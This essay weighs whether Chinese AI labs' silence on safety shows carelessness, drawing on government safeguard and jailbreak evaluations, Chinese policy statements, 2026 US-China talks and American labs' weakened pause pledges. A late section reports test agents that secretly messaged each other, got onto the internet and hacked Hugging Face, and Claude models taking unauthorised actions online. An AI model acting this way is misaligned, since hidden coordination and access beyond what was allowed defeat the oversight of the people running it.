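The American government was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". But a biased choice of tests is unlikely to explain a gap between 94 percent and 8 percent.

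CAISI's later assessments are less uniform. Those of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not test safeguards against misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did test them, and is the clearest exception to step 2. Z.ai had published no results on the model's safeguards, its resistance to hijacking or its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Someone reasoning from that silence would have expected the model to have little protection.

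None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI considered succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones, against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. These jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

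The protection had large gaps. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but required it to develop working attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Z.ai had apparently put real work into safeguards without reporting it, but had neglected some of the most important risks. GLM-5.2 may have picked up some of its caution from American models' answers in its training data, in which case Z.ai deserves less credit.

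Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted attacks despite its safeguards, and it was better at them than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI scored K3 at 32 percent and GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks.

CAISI's method makes the Chinese models look worse than the services built on them. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its service. It tested the American models' safeguards with the filters the public gets. This comparison is right for someone worried about what a criminal can do with a downloaded model. It is less suitable for judging how much effort each company puts into safety, because a Chinese company may have put much of its effort into the filters.

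### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation run by Brian Tse, tests the companies' own online services where it can, so its results reflect any filters those services use. Its risk monitor covers 47 models and five risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It plots each model's capability score against its safety score. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued that capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line. According to Cognitive Revolution, closed models, most of them American, are on or slightly above the line, while open-weight models, most of them Chinese, tend to fall below it.

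Concordia therefore reaches roughly the same ranking as the US government, though it uses a different method and has no interest in embarrassing Chinese companies. That makes it hard to dismiss the weakness of Chinese safeguards as American propaganda or a side effect of removing the filters. But the comparison doesn't separate nationality from openness, so it can't show which matters more.

The monitor also provides some evidence of safety improvements that labs did not publish. Its first results, from 2025, appear in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index among all models had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude models stayed consistently low. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first,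 but their cyber risk then fell. These companies' models were becoming more capable at the same time, so the most likely explanation is that their safeguards had improved.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One would expect this if companies mostly fix the problems that customers and regulators notice. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its monitor in July, so a change in the tests may account for some of the increase. Both reports covered frontier models in general.

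### What weak safeguards reveal about effort

Weak safeguards are better evidence of low effort than silence is. A careful lab could easily have reasons not to publish, but it has fewer reasons to release a model that complies with nearly every malicious request. Suppose 15 percent of careful labs and 70 percent of careless ones would release such a model. An observer who initially thought a lab had a 30 percent chance of being careful would lower that estimate to about 8 percent after seeing the release, well below the 18 to 27 percent that silence alone might justify. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

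But a weak safeguard doesn't show why it is weak. The lab may never have looked for the danger, the allegation in step 2. It may have found the danger and released the model anyway. Or it may have lacked the computing power to fix what it found.

Scarce computing power is a poor excuse for not checking whether a model will help with attacks, though it is a reasonable one for doing little extra safety training, especially at a lab already struggling to keep up. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. Moonshot could have found out just as quickly, before the release, that K3 would help with attacks.

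A lab might also test thoroughly but do little about refusals because it considers them pointless in an open-weight model, whose users can remove them. In that case, weak refusals would not show that the lab had ignored the risk. But a lab that took this reasoning seriously would have to consider removing the dangerous ability or keeping the weights private. Moonshot has said it removed the dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks.

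"Never looked" is now the least likely explanation for Z.ai's silence. The company published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 in June, but its August announcement of GLM-5.3 gave the older model a score of 24.4 on ExploitBench, almost the same as the 24 percent in the British and American results. Z.ai may have run the test before or after releasing GLM-5.2, or copied someone else's figure, but it knew the result by August.

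Step 2 is therefore more accurate for some labs than for others. It was wrong about Z.ai in June 2026, when the company had published nothing on GLM-5.2's safeguards but had built some that worked. It was more accurate for DeepSeek in 2025, because DeepSeek's safeguards were poor even if the anonymous report of private testing was correct. Moonshot seems to have done little to prevent K3 from being used for hacking, then acted within about three months of the government tests. None of these tests reveals much about preparation for loss of control, because a model's refusals measure how well it resists misuse by people.

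### Setting aside OpenAI and Anthropic

Labenz concedes that American safeguards are stronger on average, but he said "a lot" of the reported gap would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving the other American companies with only a slim edge. The notes to his episode use the stronger word "most."

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek can't settle this, because all four American models it tested came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures of 12 times and 94 percent therefore compare DeepSeek only with the two American companies that are strongest on safety. People who cite the figures as a comparison between China and America leave out Google, Meta and xAI.

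The Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 allow a rough check. The table averages them for five American and three Chinese companies, with letter grades converted to the usual four-point scale.

| Measure | All five American companies | Without OpenAI and Anthropic | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
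| Current harms | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.37 |

Removing OpenAI and Anthropic closes a little over 40 percent of the gap in the overall grade, which is "a lot" but not "most". It closes only a fifth of the gap in risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies disclose. The gap in current harms, which depends more on how the models behave, was small to begin with, and the Chinese companies score higher than the remaining American ones. Labenz's claim was about safeguards rather than documents, so this last row is the fairest test of it, although it barely covers weapons or loss of control.

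The overall result also depends on Google. Removing Google DeepMind too leaves Meta and xAI, which average 0.99, not far above the Chinese companies. Google's own position is uncertain. *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, placed Gemini 3 Pro only ninth on an index of risk. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group that tries to jailbreak models, ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to break, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and then Chinese models, so by his ranking some of the gap remains.

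Some labs outside China are silent too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI and Mistral, like Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's summer survey.

Labenz's comparison is lopsided because he removes the two best American companies but no Chinese ones. The grades cover only three Chinese companies, so removing the best two would leave just DeepSeek. Still, the comparison is useful for judging whether carelessness is a Chinese trait, and it suggests that a company's place in the industry matters as well as its nationality. It is much less useful for judging whether the world would be safer with American or Chinese companies in the lead, because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the leading companies.

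## Does the labs' silence show what the Chinese state would do?

Step 3 of the argument is that the Chinese state does not take catastrophic risk seriously, and step 4 is that it will not slow down. What companies publish is weak evidence for either claim. Beijing has its own scientists, regulators and diplomats, and by the end of 2026 they had said and done a good deal about AI that outsiders can examine directly. This record contradicts the blunter versions of step 3. It gives some support to step 4, but mainly to the narrow claim that China will not join a slowdown on terms set by American companies.

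### From companies to the government

The Chinese government probably knows more about its AI labs than the public does. Companies must pass the Cyberspace Administration's tests before they launch a chatbot, and Zhang Linghan, the law professor in Beijing, described a system that relies on labs to report promptly to the government. An American who infers Beijing's views from DeepSeek's missing safety framework overlooks what the government may learn privately. The labs could look just as silent as they do now even if the government worried a great deal about AI-designed weapons. It might prefer confidential reports, since attackers could use published results to choose which model to download.

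The labs' silence does suggest that public disclosure of catastrophic risk, at least, is not a high priority for the Chinese government. Beijing has the power to make labs publish frontier safety frameworks or the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, but it has not done so. It has made companies register their recommendation algorithms since 2022, and it requires chatbots to be tested against 31 risks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Yet when Z.ai missed the deadline it had accepted at Seoul, the government imposed no visible penalty.

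How much the lack of a disclosure rule should change an observer's view of Beijing depends on how likely a government that takes catastrophic risk seriously would be to lack one too. Suppose that chance is 60 percent, and that it is 95 percent for an indifferent government. Someone who started at 50 percent would then put the chance that Beijing takes the risk seriously at about 39 percent. The 60 percent is a guess, but a much lower figure would be hard to defend, because even in the United States the best-known disclosure law is a California law, not a federal one.

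Once an observer has taken into account that no Chinese law requires the labs to publish on safety, their silence adds very little evidence about what the state would do. Companies often stay silent when no law requires them to publish, whatever their government believes.

### What the state has said about catastrophe

Chinese scientists took up AI safety before the state did. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, found that concern about the safety of the most advanced AI surfaced around 2020 among prominent computer scientists and influential policy advisers. By 2024, Carnegie reported growing evidence of a significant shift in how scientists and officials viewed AI safety. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024, the Communist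 Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

In February 2025, the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan and named AI safety among the hazards officials must prepare for. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, pointed out that this puts AI alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The listing is modest evidence of concern, since a national emergency plan covers almost every kind of emergency. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

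The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity authorities published in September 2024 and have since revised twice. The first version described a future in which AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

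Despite its name, this document is guidance for a whole industry rather than a frontier safety framework like Anthropic's. It does not oblige any lab to publish a test result or hold back a model. But it is strong evidence that the Chinese state knows about loss of control and does not regard it as an American fantasy.

Xi himself has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. He did so in July 2026, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, where specialists on Chinese technology policy discussed the speech, the editors took his decision to speak as a further sign of the government's focus on AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he made the same point in Washington in September, while President Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He repeated it in Shenzhen in November.

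Foreign policy could explain much of this. DigiChina's editors described the Shanghai conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month, which Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) presented as China's alternative to joining a Western-led effort to pace AI development. A promise to keep AI under human control appeals to countries that fear domination by American companies, and Beijing gives up nothing by making it, so even a government indifferent to AI safety could easily do so.

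A 16 November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is harder to explain as diplomacy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might come to pursue aims people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s main readers are Party officials, who don't need reassurance about China's image abroad. But the article came out three days before Xi met Trump, some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

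At least one state think tank has been less alarmed, ranking loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Its ranking fits with Chinese testing, which concentrates on content and, more recently, on hacking. It also shows that Chinese state bodies disagree about the risk. The analysts may doubt the danger, or they may only think it is further away than fraud, leaks and unrest. Step 3 requires that they doubt it, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether they do.

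Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, offered a version of the second reading in September. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xu said Chinese labs could not yet perceive the risks American labs were describing, and that they should build faster. Huawei makes the chips on which Chinese companies train their models, so it would profit if they followed his advice. But he assumes that the dangers appear at a level of capability China has not reached. Someone who believes this may take the danger seriously and still see no reason to act on it yet.

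### The two meanings of *anquan*

The meaning of all these statements depends on the word *anquan*, which can refer to both safety and security. The Center for a New American Security and the China Media Project interpret it mainly as political control. On their reading, a Chinese official who promises "AI *anquan*" is promising that chatbots will not contradict the Party, and Americans who take this as a shared concern about catastrophe are mistaken.

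The rules that companies have to follow support this reading, because they are mostly about content. A Chinese official who says "loss of control" could likewise mean either a system acting against its operators' intentions or the Party losing control over what people read.

Still, writers use the word in both senses, and the context often shows which one they mean. *Qiushi*'s warning about AI with goals of its own and the Governance Framework's passage about self-copying systems can't be about censorship. The emergency plan is more ambiguous, since an "AI safety incident" might be a runaway system, a data leak or a wave of fake videos that sets off a protest. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis translates the word as "safety/security" unless the context settles the meaning, which is sensible for anyone quoting Chinese policy.

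The two concerns can also reinforce each other. A party that insists on controlling every powerful institution has reason to fear a powerful AI system that nobody controls. But they can also compete, because a regulator that spends its time checking answers about Tiananmen has less time to check answers about pathogens. The compulsory tests suggest that the competition has mattered more in practice.

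### What the state has done

China has slowed its AI industry before. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. Baidu and other developers waited while the government decided what chatbots were allowed to say. Regulators drafted and revised rules for generative AI, then began approving products one by one. For more than five months, Chinese companies that were already behind could not compete for ordinary users at home.

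Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, described Beijing as ready to crush innovation at the frontier to preserve ideological purity (Singer 2025). If he is right, the general claim that China will never accept harm to its AI industry is false. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why the Party would accept such harm for the sake of censorship but not for survival.

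The episode is a limited precedent for pacing, though. Regulators delayed public launches but did not restrict training, so Baidu could keep improving its model while it waited. Pacing would restrict training, or at least the release of more capable models. The government also softened its rules. Its April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version required only that they take effective steps to improve the data.

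That retreat fits a pattern that *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces back to 2017, in which Chinese policy swings between control and growth depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position. In 2023, China was well behind and its economy was weak, so companies got more room. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Chinese leaders who felt secure about the country's technology might accept more restraint than leaders struggling to catch up. American chip controls, which keep China behind, could then make a Chinese slowdown less likely. Euronews took the opposite view, arguing that a country doesn't usually agree to slow down when it has nearly closed the gap.

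| Statement or measure | What it covers | Does it bind the labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules and approvals (since 2023) | Mostly political and social content | Yes |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | AI incidents, with no clear line between safety and security | No, it binds officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Weapons knowledge and loss of control, among many other risks | No |
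| Xi's speech in Shanghai (July 2026) | Human control of AI | No |
| *Qiushi* article (November 2026) | An intelligence explosion and human survival | No |

The binding measures mostly concern content, and the texts that discuss catastrophe don't require anything of the companies. Whether step 3 holds therefore depends on what "taking the risk seriously" means. The step is probably false if it means believing that the danger is real, at least for parts of the leadership and many of its advisers, but still largely true if it means making companies bear costs to reduce the danger. Americans who cite Xi's speeches against the race argument tend to use the first sense, and those who dismiss the speeches use the second.

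### Chinese answers to the calls for a slowdown

The journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists on China and AI after noticing how often people in the industry defended a strategy by pointing to China, which they admitted they did not understand. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the reasoning he kept hearing, which is that America should slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. The last claim is step 4, and the argument assumes it without giving support or mentioning what the labs publish. Better evidence for that claim came in autumn 2026, when Chinese officials, scientists and executives said what they thought of slowing down.

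The official reaction came first and was hostile. Two days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which combined pacing with tighter chip controls on China, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion fearmongering that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), the ministry was responding to Amodei's demand for continued limits on chip sales. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) goes further than Guo did by interpreting his remarks to mean that Xi, like Trump, had rejected a slowdown.

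The state newspaper Global Times published two articles that week in which Chinese experts attacked American motives. In the first, Chen reported the argument that the winner of a race could not escape the risks of AI and that cooperation was the only way forward. Western supporters of pacing often make the same argument. In the second, Qi quoted experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both wanted to contain China, but who also asked the major economies for more coordination and for open, inclusive governance. Neither article is a reliable guide to what Beijing would sign, but a newspaper preparing its readers for a refusal of all limits would have little reason to print the argument for cooperation.

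Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment found, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, that official Chinese criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and touched only lightly on pacing. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had raised the idea of a slowdown. Chinese media covered their statements, but the government did not officially comment. The denunciations began only after Amodei's essay, which described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and proposed holding Chinese companies back.

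This timing supports Sheehan and Zhuang's reading but doesn't prove it, because Amodei's essay also drew far more attention in the United States than the earlier statements. It also appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when the ministry had other reasons to take a firm line.

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Both objections are also common in America. In private, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response, though Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". Outsiders can't check private conversations, and people who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to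 American ideas. Even so, these conversations are more direct evidence on the question than DeepSeek's publication record.

### "Development is paramount"

The clearest refusals came from scientists who advise the government. On 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing down, an international forum on AI governance in Hong Kong discussed the idea, the South China Morning Post reported the next day. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the forum, "Development is paramount," and opposed "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another".

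That objection would apply equally to a Chinese or an American proposal to slow down, so it is better evidence for step 4 than anything the Foreign Ministry said in September. But Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Those are roughly the systems that worry Amodei, so the disagreement is partly about when to act. Gao would wait until such a system exists, while supporters of pacing want to slow down before anyone builds one.

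Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the speed of development. He wanted empirical evidence and market forces to decide it. He proposed treating AI safety like civil aviation, with strict requirements for companies but encouragement for new technology. Aviation regulators stop products they consider unsafe. In 2019, China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. A country could follow Gong's model and still delay a dangerous AI system for months, although it would not agree in advance to a slower pace for the whole industry.

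Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who moderated the panel, was more worried. He warned that the leading developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, Gao's exception would be hard to apply, because nobody could be sure which systems it covered until those systems had exceeded their limits.

International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) summed up the Chinese position as targeted safeguards instead of a slowdown. That is a fair summary of Gao and Gong's views. Both have influence, but neither speaks for the government, and statements in a panel discussion are not commitments.

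Chinese developers are working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. This is the technology that American supporters of pacing fear most. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese companies were competing with American ones to achieve it by June 2026. In November, jacquesthibs noted that Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Z.ai had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, so a lab can be careful about a release without wanting to slow its research.

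These ambitions show what the companies will do if nobody stops them, but not whether the state would stop them. Baidu waited to launch in the spring of 2023, even though it was eager to go ahead.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI became more prominent each time. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, the two sides discussed AI and cybersecurity only lightly. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's official summary mentioned competition over technology. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, was more hopeful and credited the meeting with helping to make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

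Negotiators prepared the next step in September as part of their trade talks. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

At the Washington summit later that month, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Analysts in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups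 because they could keep disputes from escalating.

The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology. The name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are negotiating about machines far more capable than humans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "SI" and China's State Council wrote "AI". *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI", although the White House had announced that both sides would use the new term.

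Beijing soon called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it. The article also reported that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found that the Chinese record of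 the meeting was short and contained little further detail. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent named one specific commitment, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This extends a 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of the announced results limits how fast either country develops AI, since they include no cap on training, no delay before releases and no inspections. Someone who predicted in January that China would not agree to slow down in 2026 would have been right, but the same was true of the United States, which refused more explicitly. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety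 Coordination* (2026). Xi risked little by asking for coordination that Trump was unlikely to accept, so his request is weak evidence that he would have accepted firm limits.

### Which kind of slowdown China has refused

"China will not slow down" can mean that China would refuse a pause designed by American companies, that it would not slow down under any circumstances, or that it would refuse even a mutual pause in which each side could check the other's compliance. Chinese voices have clearly refused the first kind of pause. Gao's remarks amount to refusing any general pause, with an exception for systems that escape their design. China has given no official answer on a mutual, verified pause, because the American government has not publicly proposed one. Bessent was therefore predicting China's response to an offer that had not been made when he said the Chinese won't pause.

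The same refusals can be strong evidence for one of these claims and weak evidence for another. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the observer starts at 50 percent in each row.

| Evidence | Claim | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs publish little about catastrophic risk | China would refuse even a mutual, verified pause | 80% | 70% | 53% |
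| Chinese officials and advisers rejected the American calls | China would refuse even a mutual, verified pause | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Chinese officials and advisers rejected the American calls | China would refuse a pause that American companies designed and paired with chip controls | 95% | 10% | 90% |

The labs' silence barely changes the observer's estimate, because labs with no legal duty to publish would mostly be silent under either kind of government. The explicit refusals change it more, but they are still only weak evidence about a mutual pause. A government open to one would also have denounced Amodei's essay, because it would have resented the chip controls and had no reason to concede anything before negotiations began. If a reader thinks such a government would have stayed quiet, the 60 percent should be lower, and the refusals then count for more.

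Two other reasons to expect China to refuse a mutual pause are stronger than the labs' silence, and both would apply even if DeepSeek published a safety framework. First, China is behind in AI, so a pause would preserve the American lead. In 2020, Beijing declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs, and it could make the same argument about AI. Second, foreigners would have to inspect Chinese data centres to verify a pause, which a secretive state would find hard to accept.

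## Do American labs' public statements predict restraint?

The argument that Chinese labs' silence on safety shows carelessness assumes that publishing about safety is a sign of care. The leading American labs publish a great deal about catastrophic risk, so their record can test that assumption. If it is right, they should also hold back when doing so is expensive. In 2026 they sometimes did, for weeks at a time, but their published promises were a poor guide to when they would hold back or for how long.

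### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarizes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. As worded there, the commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

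Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, an aggregator's summary of reporting by Axios, Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. The company would therefore carry on when it believed rivals were close. Treasury Secretary Bessent applied similar reasoning to countries when he said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't.

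The Future of Life Institute found in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. xAI, the fifth American company in the institute's index, had a framework but no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. So by the summer, an outsider could not count on any of the five published frameworks to make a company pause if its competitors did not.

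The institute's reviewers found other weaknesses. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release if executives wanted to go ahead. The institute concluded that at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, reassuring public messages did not match commercial conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is true of companies that publish a lot, the absence of a document is also uncertain evidence of what a company does.

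There is a case for the weaker promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the British AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also welcomes the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. But if Anthropic would never have kept the old promise under pressure, anyone who took it at face value between 2023 and 2026 overestimated the company's restraint.

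### The hacks of July 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, the hacking tests that Z.ai also used on GLM-5.3. But they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal software server, reached the internet through that server, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the tests.

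OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside tester had left an internet connection open by mistake. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. OpenAI and Anthropic both had gaps in their monitoring, even though they had published frameworks for catastrophic risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its security drive in the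 spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Both companies then paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework, and it released Astra in early September.

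Anthropic's public statements gave the wrong impression of what it was doing. On 14 August, it said its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which has traditionally sounded less cautious than Anthropic, announced a pause four days later. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. That pause had probably begun by 14 August.

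In the same post, Anthropic said that in April it had frozen changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Someone who judged Anthropic in mid-August only by its remarks on pausing would have missed this restraint. Step 2 may involve the same mistake about Chinese labs.

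These pauses were short, and they came after the damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pauses were about as long as Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, although Z.ai had published no framework. Delaying a release and pausing training are different kinds of restraint, but how much each company had published would not have predicted how long it would wait.

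### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the entire internet.

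Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

Elon Musk replied within hours, "Dario is right," and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The head of Google DeepMind had agreed by that evening, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Musk's endorsement shows how little such a statement can reveal about a company, since the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that summer of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI.

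Critics found no sacrifice that matched Amodei's stated concern. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic held the sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO.

A company can believe in a danger and still refuse to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of the leading labs, said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If the employees were right, a lab's failure to slow down is stronger evidence of pressure from rivals than of insincerity, and DeepSeek could offer the same excuse.

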